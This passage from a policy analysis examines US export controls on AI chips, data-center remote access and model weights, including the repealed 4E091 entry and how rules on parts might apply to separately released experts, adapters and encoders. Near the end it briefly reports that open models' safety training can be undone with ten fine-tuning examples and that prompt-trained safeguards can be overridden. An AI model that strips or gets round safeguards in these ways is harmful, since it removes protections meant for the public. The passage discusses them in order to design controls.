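The threshold is low for a commercial data center. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 newer processors, would exceed it. But 758 H100s are still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million processor-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower links. 758 of those processors would take about five months to do the same training.

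An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between linked sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If three linked sites each provide 5,000,000 units to Chinese companies, the total is 15,000,000 and the control applies. Unlinked sites of the same size would each be below the threshold.

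Unlike Commerce's interpretation for machine tools, this control adds up pieces in different places, which few American controls do. It works because computers need a connection to act as one machine, and the operator knows about the connection. It is less clear what happens if a Chinese customer rents 10,000,000 units from each of three unrelated operators and coordinates the work itself. Slow links between the sites would make training harder but would matter much less for running finished models.

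The control has no de minimis exemption for foreign products with little American content. Suppose a foreign manufacturer builds a $200 million data-center module containing $30 million of controlled American chips. The chips are 15 percent of its value, so the usual 25 percent limit would exempt the module in most countries. Under the new rule, the manufacturer still needs a license if it knows the module will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

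A change of use can also trigger the license requirement. A data center in Norway would not need a license under this control to buy 2,000 H100s for local banks. If it later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would need one, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

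The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. The same processors could train a language model overnight, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its tenants are running.

The data-center control covers everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory. Memory alone cannot provide computing power, and it already has its own license requirement.

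The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could themselves face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

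### Objections from the industry

Data-center operators have grounds to complain that Commerce changed its position after they had invested. Commerce's 2009 and 2014 opinions suggested that renting out computing power was outside export law. As late as May 2026, its guidance allowed genuine data-center operators to keep using chips they had already installed "until further notice", according to Mondaq. Six months later, some of them had 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster call some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". They advise companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how officials will add sites together.

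Southeast Asian governments worry about investment. The Korean article *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (Park, 2026) cites a Bloomberg interview with Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister. Ong expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and planned data centers, especially in Malaysia. That November, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of powerful chips.

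The United States replies that the control is a "logical extension" of existing ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that a Chinese company gets the same computing power from a chip whether it owns or rents it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen anyone outside the bureau write one of its rules.

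The reply is convincing about the purpose of the control, but renting differs from owning in an important way, because an operator can cut off a tenant in minutes and nobody can recall a chip once it is in Shenzhen. A Chinese company that can no longer rent may also try harder to smuggle chips. Officials could use case-by-case review to take account of this, for example by approving tenants who accept monitoring.

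The rule also appears to leave a gap within the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the country and use them from abroad. Export controls do not cover chips delivered to a data center in Texas, because the chips have not left the country.

### Evidence of smuggling

Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of them.

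Part of their evidence comes from customs statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. Ordinary servers normally produce such a gap too, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of between $350,000 and $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

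The prices are good evidence that AI servers took this route, but they do not prove that every shipment was illegal, because the United States began considering licenses for H200s in January 2026. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also rests partly on private data. Even if the true figure is half that, smugglers have moved hundreds of times as much computing power as the new data-center threshold allows.

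Suppliers reacted in the weeks around the rule's release. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Some data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

### How far memory limits Chinese production

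Huawei can use its stock of TSMC dies only if it can get enough memory to go with them. Each 910C chip uses eight memory stacks, so a million chips would need 8 million stacks.

SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory manufacturer, could make about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 processors.

Chinese companies had built up a large stock of Samsung memory before the December 2024 control took effect. SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the main limit on Huawei's output once that stock ran out.

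This was a forecast, and Huawei announced the same month that it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design in processors due in 2026. If its suppliers can make that memory in volume, the limit will be looser than SemiAnalysis expected. Still, memory is a much better target for a parts control than the chips in a drone, because few companies can make it, every processor of this kind needs several stacks, and a higher price does not add production capacity.

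### Parts for chipmaking machines

The memory control will lose its effect as China learns to make the stacks, and its ability to make them depends on the machines in its factories. Chinese toolmakers that cannot import a complete etching machine can try to build one around imported vacuum pumps, valves and power supplies. Commerce's end-use control covers listed items that will help develop or produce chipmaking equipment or its components in China. But an ordinary valve may not be on the list, and the American rule may not apply to a supplier in Japan or Europe.

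By early December 2026 Congress had not closed the gap that the AI Action Plan described. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues listed two bills as still pending. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit authority over rented computing power.

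## Model weights as a controlled export, 2025 to 2026

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful AI model, but a buyer who obtains a finished model can skip the training. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set country quotas for chips and went unenforced. The department removed the entry 22 months later, but the entry's wording shows how hard it is to fit weights into a list built for goods.

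### What the entry covered

The entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It covered the "parameters", or model weights, of any AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and defined a parameter as "any value learned during training". Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

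The entry included a worked example for a simple network. For each piece of training data, every weight takes two operations to produce an output and four more to correct the weights afterwards, so

operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data.

By this formula, a model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion pieces of text takes

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

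which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion pieces it would be just above.

The bureau chose to control model weights, the part that a foreign buyer would find hardest to make. It reasoned that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

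Exporters needed a license for every destination, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, provided they stored the weights securely. Other buyers faced a presumption of denial. The entry also applied to weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to American controls. Customers abroad could still use a model over the internet, because the rule restricted the weights and not access to their output.

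### A threshold that rose with open models

The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. It also excluded some closed models, meaning those whose weights are not public. To apply this second exclusion, officials would take the most capable published model and estimate how many operations it would take to match it using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If that number is *M*, the real threshold was

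the larger of 10²⁶ and *M*.

If somebody published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a license. *M* was not supposed to fall when training methods improved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the resulting exemption can only grow, because each better open model exempts more closed ones from the controls. But if the bureau's premise is right, this growth does little harm, because the newly exempt models are worse than one that is already free.

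More seriously, the wording compared the computing power used to train two models, not their abilities. The bureau noted that companies with closed models have private methods that get more capability from the same computing power. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore be better than the best open model and still be exempt.

### Further training and borrowed data

A company that fine-tuned a published model but kept the result private had an allowance. The new model stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of *M*, whichever was higher. (The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

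For example, suppose that the best open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that *M* is also 9 × 10²⁵. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the general threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, but stays within the allowance and needs no license. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵, it needs one. Most fine-tuning uses far fewer operations than this, so the allowance covered nearly every model derived from an open one, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

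A technical note covered distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. This can pass on much of the existing model's ability without copying its weights. If more than 10 percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single existing model, the operations used to generate that data also counted. If the existing model's weights were also unpublished, all the operations used to train it counted too. A small model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore come under the entry if a fifth of its training used text from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

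Different versions of the generating model counted as one, so a company could not avoid the rule by switching between them. It is less clear whether a company could have avoided it by using a dozen unrelated models, each for 9 percent or less of the training.

### Fractions, adapters and single experts

The entry had no catch-all for components and did not use the term "specially designed". Whether it covered parts of a model depended on the words "any value learned during training". In the table, "text" means the rule settles the question, and "inference" means the answer is an interpretation no official or court has confirmed.

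| What the exporter sends | License under 4E091? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a closed model above the threshold | Yes, unless an exception applies | Text |
| Half of those weights | Probably | Inference from "any value" |
| A compressed copy of those weights | Yes if foreign-made; presumably also if American | Text for foreign-made weights; otherwise inference |
| An adapter for that model, without the model | Probably | Inference |
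| An unpublished adapter for a published model | No, if its training is within the allowance | Inference from the rule on derived models |
| One expert network taken out of that model | Probably | Inference from "any value" |
| One expert network trained separately, below the threshold | Probably not | Inference |
| Training code or a description of the design | No | Text |

The entry set no minimum quantity and did not require a complete set of weights, so an exporter could not have avoided it by sending a model in three files. Read literally, it covered even a single weight from a controlled model, though officials would surely have ignored an export that small.

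Another part of the rule shows that the drafters had thought about weights leaving in pieces. It is in the conditions for approved data-center operators, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. They also had to use a narrow, secured interface wherever somebody could extract the weights within six months. For weights that fill a terabyte, that means any connection faster than about

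10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second,

which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

The adapter is harder to classify. Its learned values are useful only with the large model, so it is natural to call them parameters "for" that model. But an exporter could argue that the adapter is a separate small model, trained with perhaps a millionth of the threshold compute. The drafters addressed fine-tuned models but not fine-tuning supplied on its own.

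The clearest gap in the control concerns separately trained experts, which are sub-networks in a model that uses only some of them at a time. If ten firms each train one expert with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a buyer joins them, the combined model has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, yet no firm has exported anything above the threshold. This is similar to shipping the milling machine in separate crates, although it works only if separately trained experts perform well together. The conditions for data centers barred operators from training a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the allied countries, but that rule concerned where training took place and depended on someone knowing what the parts would become.

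### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but most companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Akin, notes that the department also issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

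The formal repeal took another 18 months. The bureau sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The rule of 19 November 2026 on chips and data centers removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms.

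No entry on the Commerce list now names the weights of general-purpose models. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the Commerce regulations, like almost everything else of American origin. An exporter therefore needs a license to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or if it knows that the buyer will use them for a missile or a chemical weapon. Weights trained for a particular weapon might also be covered by an existing entry for that weapon's software or technology. But an American company can probably send the weights of its best chatbot to an ordinary firm in most countries without a license, though it usually won't, because it wants to keep them secret.

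### Why published weights escape export controls

The Wassenaar lists have a public-domain exemption much like the missile regime's. Their general notes exclude technology and software that anyone may pass on, and the EU's list copies those notes. American law goes further, because the Commerce regulations generally do not apply at all to technology or software that somebody has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website.

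The rules on specially designed parts and the end-use controls apply only to items that are subject to the regulations. A published encoder is outside the regulations, even if its developer made it solely for a controlled system. This is true whether officials class weights as software or as technology, because the exclusion for published material covers both. The exclusion does not cover hardware, so publishing a gyroscope's drawings does not free the gyroscope itself from control.

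Some releases are less clearly public. Many developers publish weights under a license that forbids certain uses, such as military use. Such a ban does not stop people from sharing the weights, so they probably still count as published. Weights sent only to approved researchers who promise not to share them probably do not count as published.

American law already makes exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Some published encryption software remains subject to the regulations, and so do certain files for making guns when someone posts them online in a form ready for a machine tool or 3D printer. According to its control list, Commerce controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for its informational value. Officials could apply the same reasoning to weights, which also perform a function when a computer runs them.

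### The dispute over open weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". Outside researchers can test a model's safety and study defenses against attacks only if they have access to it. Small firms can use open models to build products that the large developers lack the expertise to make, and the bureau noted that many of the best translation programs came from such firms.

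Technology companies want to keep this freedom. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that in July 2026, 25 companies and organizations signed a letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Some had a commercial interest, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. But OpenAI and Google, which keep their leading models closed, added their names within a day.

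There is also a free-speech argument against requiring a license to publish weights. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers as one can by reading source code. But a license requirement would restrain researchers before they publish, and American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints.

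Critics can use the bureau's reasoning against the exclusion for published weights. The bureau applied a presumption of denial partly because a single leak could give terrorists permanent access to a model, and because users with the weights can more easily remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights deliberately gives everyone that access. Under 4E091, a developer needed a license to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil but could legally publish them worldwide.

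The exclusion fits scientific papers better than model weights. Someone who reads a paper on rocket engines still has to build the engine, which can take decades, as it did in India, but downloaded weights are ready to run.

How much a restriction could achieve depends on what other countries publish. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread global use of Chinese open-weight models, which an American rule would not remove. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, and finds that the gap has recently narrowed.

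These facts make a strong case against restricting open models that only match what is already available. The case is much weaker for a model well ahead of every other open one, because publishing it would give away something nobody could otherwise download. A license requirement limited to such models would be easier to defend than a general one, though it would still need to survive a free-speech challenge and would protect the lead only for months.

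### Modified models in other AI laws

AI safety laws also have to define when a modified model is still the same model, mainly to establish who is responsible for it. Publishing a model's weights does not generally exempt it from these laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, relieves open-source developers of some duties, but not if their models pose "systemic risk".

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had the most detailed wording. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Smaller changes would have produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Derivatives also included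 unmodified copies and copies "combined with other software".

California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, has no derivative clause. It adds the computing power of the original training to that of any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The technical note in 4E091 had a similar purpose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

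Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out its training compute, the company uses a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes such risk. The Commission calls the one-third threshold indicative, so it is not a strict limit.

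These tests can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and *M* is the same. Another company then spends $50 million training it for a further 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps the result private.

- Under SB 1047, the company would have become the developer of a new covered model.
- Under the EU guidelines, it would not become a provider, because 3.5 ÷ 12 is about 29 percent.
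- Under 4E091, its allowance would have been 25 percent of *M*, or 3 × 10²⁵, so it would have needed a license to export the new weights. It could have avoided this by publishing them.

If the company supplied only an adapter, SB 1047 might not have covered it, because the bill defined each kind of derivative as a "copy" of a covered model, and an adapter alone does not contain one.

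## Applying the rules on parts to released model components

No American rule now requires a developer to get permission before publishing model weights. To show what the rules on parts could add, this section imagines a rule covering "restricted models", those trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the threshold in the repealed entry 4E091. A developer would need approval from a regulator or its own safety board before publishing a restricted model. The developer might publish it in pieces, like the milling machine in three crates.

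Few publications discuss export controls on AI at the level of parts. *Mind the Gap* (2024) comes closest. It argues that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware or software, only distinctive learning from data, so nobody could restrict their subcomponents without also restricting ordinary computing. That is a good argument for not controlling tokenizers and training code, but it does not cover weights, which store what a system has learned. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI with cryptography, which also runs on general-purpose hardware, and treats the attempt to control cryptography through the Wassenaar Arrangement as an example of what to avoid. No published work seems to have applied the rules on subsystems, linking phrases and unassembled goods to separately released model components, so the comparison below is an inference from the earlier cases.

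### Kinds of model component

The language backbone is the large network that reads and writes text, and it provides most of the capability. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, assembled a system from published parts in which the backbone had 743 billion weights and everything else had less than half a billion. When they tried several smaller backbones with the same image-reading part, the score on a hard test of questions about pictures rose from 31.9 percent with a 4-billion-weight backbone to 45.3 percent with a 14-billion-weight one. A backbone is the nearest equivalent of a large rocket stage, since few organizations can make a good one.

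General parts work with many backbones. They include vision encoders and tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model processes. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes a model family that pairs one small encoder with language models from two other developers, Alibaba and OpenAI.

Adapters are add-ons for one base model and do nothing without it.

Joining parts connect a model's other components. A projector converts an encoder's output into a form that a particular backbone can use, and a router decides which expert networks handle each piece of text. Both take little compute to train. *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a projector for an 8-billion-weight model took about 16 hours on a single processor. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained routers in 500 steps.

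The means of producing a model include training code, data and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The missile regime's reason for treating factories more severely than missiles does not apply well to AI models, because anyone with a model's weights can make more copies without a factory. Training code and data matter because they help someone make a different or better model, if they also have the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes algorithms and high-quality training environments among the things an international agreement might protect.

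### Evidence that separately trained parts work together

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, wanted organizations such as hospitals and banks to be able to contribute to a language model without handing over their records. They built the model in four steps:

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion pieces of web text.
2. For each of seven other collections, such as news, code and mathematics, they copied some of the public model's layers and trained only the copy, on 50 billion pieces of text. The original layers stayed frozen beside it, so that each new expert learned to work with them.
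3. They gave each expert a list of numbers describing its subject. Together these lists form the router, so nobody needs access to all the data to make one.
4. They joined the seven experts to the public model, which produced a model with 37 billion weights.

The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. It still averaged 51.3 without any further training of the router. Each of the seven experts, tested alone, had a lower average than the public model. Someone who tested only the individual experts would have found narrow, mostly weaker models and missed the ten-point gain from combining them.

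*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves. It starts from a finished 7-billion-weight chat model and adds experts one at a time.

| Model | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| With the math expert | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 38.9 |
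| And the code expert | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 42.3 |
| And the tool-use expert | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| And the safety expert | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |

The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and chat. Retraining one model on all the data from an early stage gave 50.5, only slightly better.

Whether experts can be combined depends on how they were trained. Kumaresan found that experts combine well only if they start from identical copies of the same model. Morrison and colleagues would have to retrain every expert if they changed the underlying model. In each of these projects, a single team also trained all the parts to a common plan.

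The experiments were small, too. By the formula in 4E091, the public model in FlexOlmo took

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations,

about one 2,400th of the threshold. Much larger experts may combine less well, or better.

### What each rule would require

The table applies the rules from the earlier cases to a developer who wants to publish a component. "Approval" means approval under the hypothetical rule for restricted models.

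| Device | What it would require of the developer | Do the facts exist for models? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed subsystems with thresholds | Get approval for any backbone or expert above a set level of compute or test score | Yes. The developer knows the compute and can run the tests |
| "Specially designed" (the missile regime's strict sense) | Get approval for a component with no use outside a restricted model | Yes for adapters, projectors and routers. Encoders and training code almost always have other uses |
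| "Designed or modified" | Get approval for a component made to suit a restricted model, even if it has other uses | Usually. Training records show which model the developer used |
| "Usable in" | Get approval for any component that would work in a restricted model | Yes, but the phrase covers nearly every encoder and tokenizer |
| Separability | Treat a bundle as restricted if users could remove or copy a restricted component inside it | Yes, and for published weights they always can |
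| Principal element | Judge whether a restricted component is the main part of a larger release | Partly. Free files have no prices, but the developer can remove the component and measure the loss |
| Exclusion of ordinary parts | Show that an unrestricted model already uses an equivalent component | Yes for published models, though "equivalent" needs a definition |
| Unassembled sets | Treat a full set of components published together as the finished model | Yes for one publisher, but not for several who act separately |
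| Aggregation | Add up the compute of components that belong together | Only if someone knows which ones belong together and what each took to train |
| End-use knowledge | Get approval if the developer knows that others will use the component in a restricted model | Sometimes before publication. Afterwards the users are mostly unknown |

The evidence for applying the linking phrases is often better for model components than it was for hardware such as the Lachman control panel. A projector's dimensions have to match its backbone, and an adapter's files often name the base model. The developer's training logs are also recent, unlike the records that American companies needed for decades-old aircraft parts.

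### Twelve experts and a router

Suppose a company plans a model with twelve experts and trains each with 10²⁵ operations, starting from a small published model. It releases one expert a month and the router in the thirteenth month. The total is

12 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

so the finished model would be restricted, although each expert is at only a tenth of the threshold.

Regulators following the missile regime would set a separate threshold for experts. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover all twelve, and is the same one the EU's AI Act uses to presume that a whole model has systemic risk. But the company could then train 24 experts of half the size. A missile designer can't do this as easily, because a rocket with 24 small motors is harder to build than one with a single large motor. Adding experts also makes a model more expensive to run, though probably not by enough to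 stop a determined company.

Customs officers would classify each month's file separately, just as they classify bicycle frames that arrive in March and wheels that arrive in June. This gap is easier to close when the files are published, because last month's expert is still online, whereas an officer inspecting the wheels cannot see where the frames went. A regulator could therefore count everything the company has already published for the same base model, much as Commerce adds up computing power across linked data centers.

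The running total would reach 10²⁶ only with the tenth expert, when nine are already public and nobody can withdraw them. The rule would work better if a company planning the full set needed approval before publishing the first expert. There should be evidence of the plan, because it is hard to organize twelve expensive training runs without writing anything down. That evidence would serve the same purpose as the letter in the Lachman case.

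The router is the worst component to base a control on, because it is the easiest to replace. Morrison and colleagues trained theirs on 5 percent of their fine-tuning data, and in FlexOlmo each expert comes with its own share of the router. If the company published the experts but withheld the router, a competent outsider could probably make another within days. Yet the router would meet even the missile regime's strict definition of "specially designed", because its only use is to join these experts.

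The case is harder if twelve unrelated companies each publish one expert, since they may not know the total compute. The experts still need a common starting model. In Kumaresan's protocol, a coordinator supplies it and collects the finished experts, so the coordinator could be required to add up the compute. This would not help if the companies had built on the same popular open model without consulting each other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for fitting a router to existing fine-tuned models, so someone who had no part in making the experts could join them.

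### Where compute totals mislead

A sum of training compute can count the same work several times, because each expert's total includes the training of the model it started from. Suppose the shared starting model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and each expert took another 6 × 10²⁴. Each expert's own total is then 10²⁵, and adding up the twelve totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. But that figure counts the starting model twelve times. If the regulator counts it once, the total is

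4 × 10²⁴ + 12 × 6 × 10²⁴ = 7.6 × 10²⁵,

which is below the threshold.

Even a correct total is a poor guide to capability if the parts do not work well together. Morrison and colleagues also trained separate models on the same subjects and averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the starting model and 49.1 for the version with a router. In a smaller FlexOlmo test with three added experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the researchers did not train each expert beside the frozen original.

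When the developers did plan for the experts to work together, total compute was a fair guide to the combined model's performance. Shi and colleagues compared the same small version, this time with a fully trained router, with a model trained jointly on all the data. At equal compute, the separately trained version scored slightly higher, 47.8 to 46.3. The joint model scored 51.5 with twice the compute.

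The share of a model's weights that someone publishes can also be a poor measure of how much of its ability they release. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained two models of the same size on the same data, each with 128 experts. In one, they restricted each document to a limited group of experts, so that related subjects came to share a group. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the restricted model lost about 1 percentage point on tests of that subject, while the ordinary model lost about 10. Publishing a quarter of the experts could therefore release nearly all of the restricted model's ability in chemistry, but a much weaker version of the ordinary model's.

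### A vision encoder and a language model

Lee and colleagues took the vision encoder from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and connected it to GLM-5.2, another developer's language model that could not process images. They changed neither part and trained only a projector with 50 million weights. The combined system answered 56.8 percent of the questions on the picture test correctly, compared with 42.3 percent when the researchers withheld the pictures. Guessing would have given about 12 percent. The pictures helped much less on tasks that involved comparing several images, where the system scored 39.6 percent with them and 37.8 percent without them.

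Suppose GLM-5.2 were a restricted model. Under a "usable in" rule, Moonshot would need approval to publish its encoder because the encoder works with GLM-5.2. The developer of almost any other encoder would need approval too. Under a "designed or modified" rule, Moonshot would not need approval, since it made the encoder for its own model. The American exclusion for ordinary parts would also exempt the encoder if an unrestricted model already used an equivalent one.

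If somebody published the whole system as a bundle, the missile regime's rule would restrict the bundle because it contains a restricted backbone that users could easily separate. The EU's principal element note would probably restrict it too, since the backbone has more than 99.9 percent of the weights.

The share of weights would be a bad test for a small but dangerous component, such as an encoder trained to pick out military targets in satellite images. A model developer can instead measure a part's importance by removing it and running the tests again. Without the pictures, this system lost about a quarter of its score. Officials had no such test for the encoders in the telescope mount, so they had to weigh price and know-how. However, the result of removing a part depends on the test chosen, and removing the target-finding encoder might barely change the score on a general picture test.

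The projector is the only part made specifically for GLM-5.2, so a rule based on design would cover it but not the encoder. As with the router, a control on the projector would delay a capable user only briefly. A developer could not rely on the projector to enforce safety rules because, as Lee and colleagues point out, any behavior trained into it works like an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger prompt can override.

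The sensible approach for this pair resembles the Wassenaar list for machine tools, which names the few parts that are hard to make. It would assess the backbone on its own and leave ordinary encoders and projectors unrestricted. An encoder specialized for a dangerous task could have its own entry.

### An adapter for an open model

In the third example, somebody wants to publish an adapter for a base model that is already public. The adapter has no other use, so it is "specially designed" for the base model in every sense of the phrase. But the hypothetical rule covers only new releases, so it does not restrict the base model. A linking phrase such as "specially designed" gives a part the status of the whole, so the adapter is unrestricted too. The adapter would also fall far below any compute threshold.

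Yet an adapter can greatly change a model's behavior. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. It also notes that the EU's thresholds for modified models miss such small changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. An adapter that disables safeguards may be the same size as one that improves a model's Portuguese, and may have taken as much compute to train.

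The Wassenaar entry for drone conversion kits is a better precedent than the linking phrases because it describes what the kit does, regardless of the aircraft's status. A similar rule could require approval for an adapter developed to give an open model a specified dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens. The developer could check whether the adapter adds that ability by running the same tests on the base model with and without the adapter.

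Such a rule would be useful only for adapters that are hard to make. Withholding an adapter may keep its skill from most people if training it takes scarce laboratory data, but not if ten examples are enough, because anyone who wants the adapter can then make one.

### How publishing differs from exporting

Export controls often work by limiting quantity, as with India's seven rocket engines. A published model has no such limit, because one download can be copied for any number of users. Quantity may matter less, though, if a control applies before the first copy leaves the developer, and few developers can train a leading backbone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A single rival developer could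 still undermine such a control by publishing an equally good model, because that would supply everyone, while a rival supplier who sells a missile arms only its buyer.

Publication also has no named end user whose purpose officials can examine. Developers can partly restore this check by releasing a model in stages. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, describes how a developer might give the weights to vetted researchers first, or release components gradually while watching for problems. But a gradual release helps only if the developer can still stop, and the later stages offer little protection if the most capable components come out early.

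In June 2026, Commerce used its power to notify an exporter individually. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a license before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the affected models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Anthropic could turn the models off because its customers reached them over the internet. Nobody can turn off a published model, and Casper and colleagues note that users download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

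Most exports are also irreversible, as defenders of licensing can point out, and officials always have to decide before the goods leave. But the supplier of a missile or an engine often keeps some influence because the buyer needs spares and training. A developer has no similar hold over people who have downloaded its weights. That is a reason to take more care before a release, and a stronger one for more capable models.

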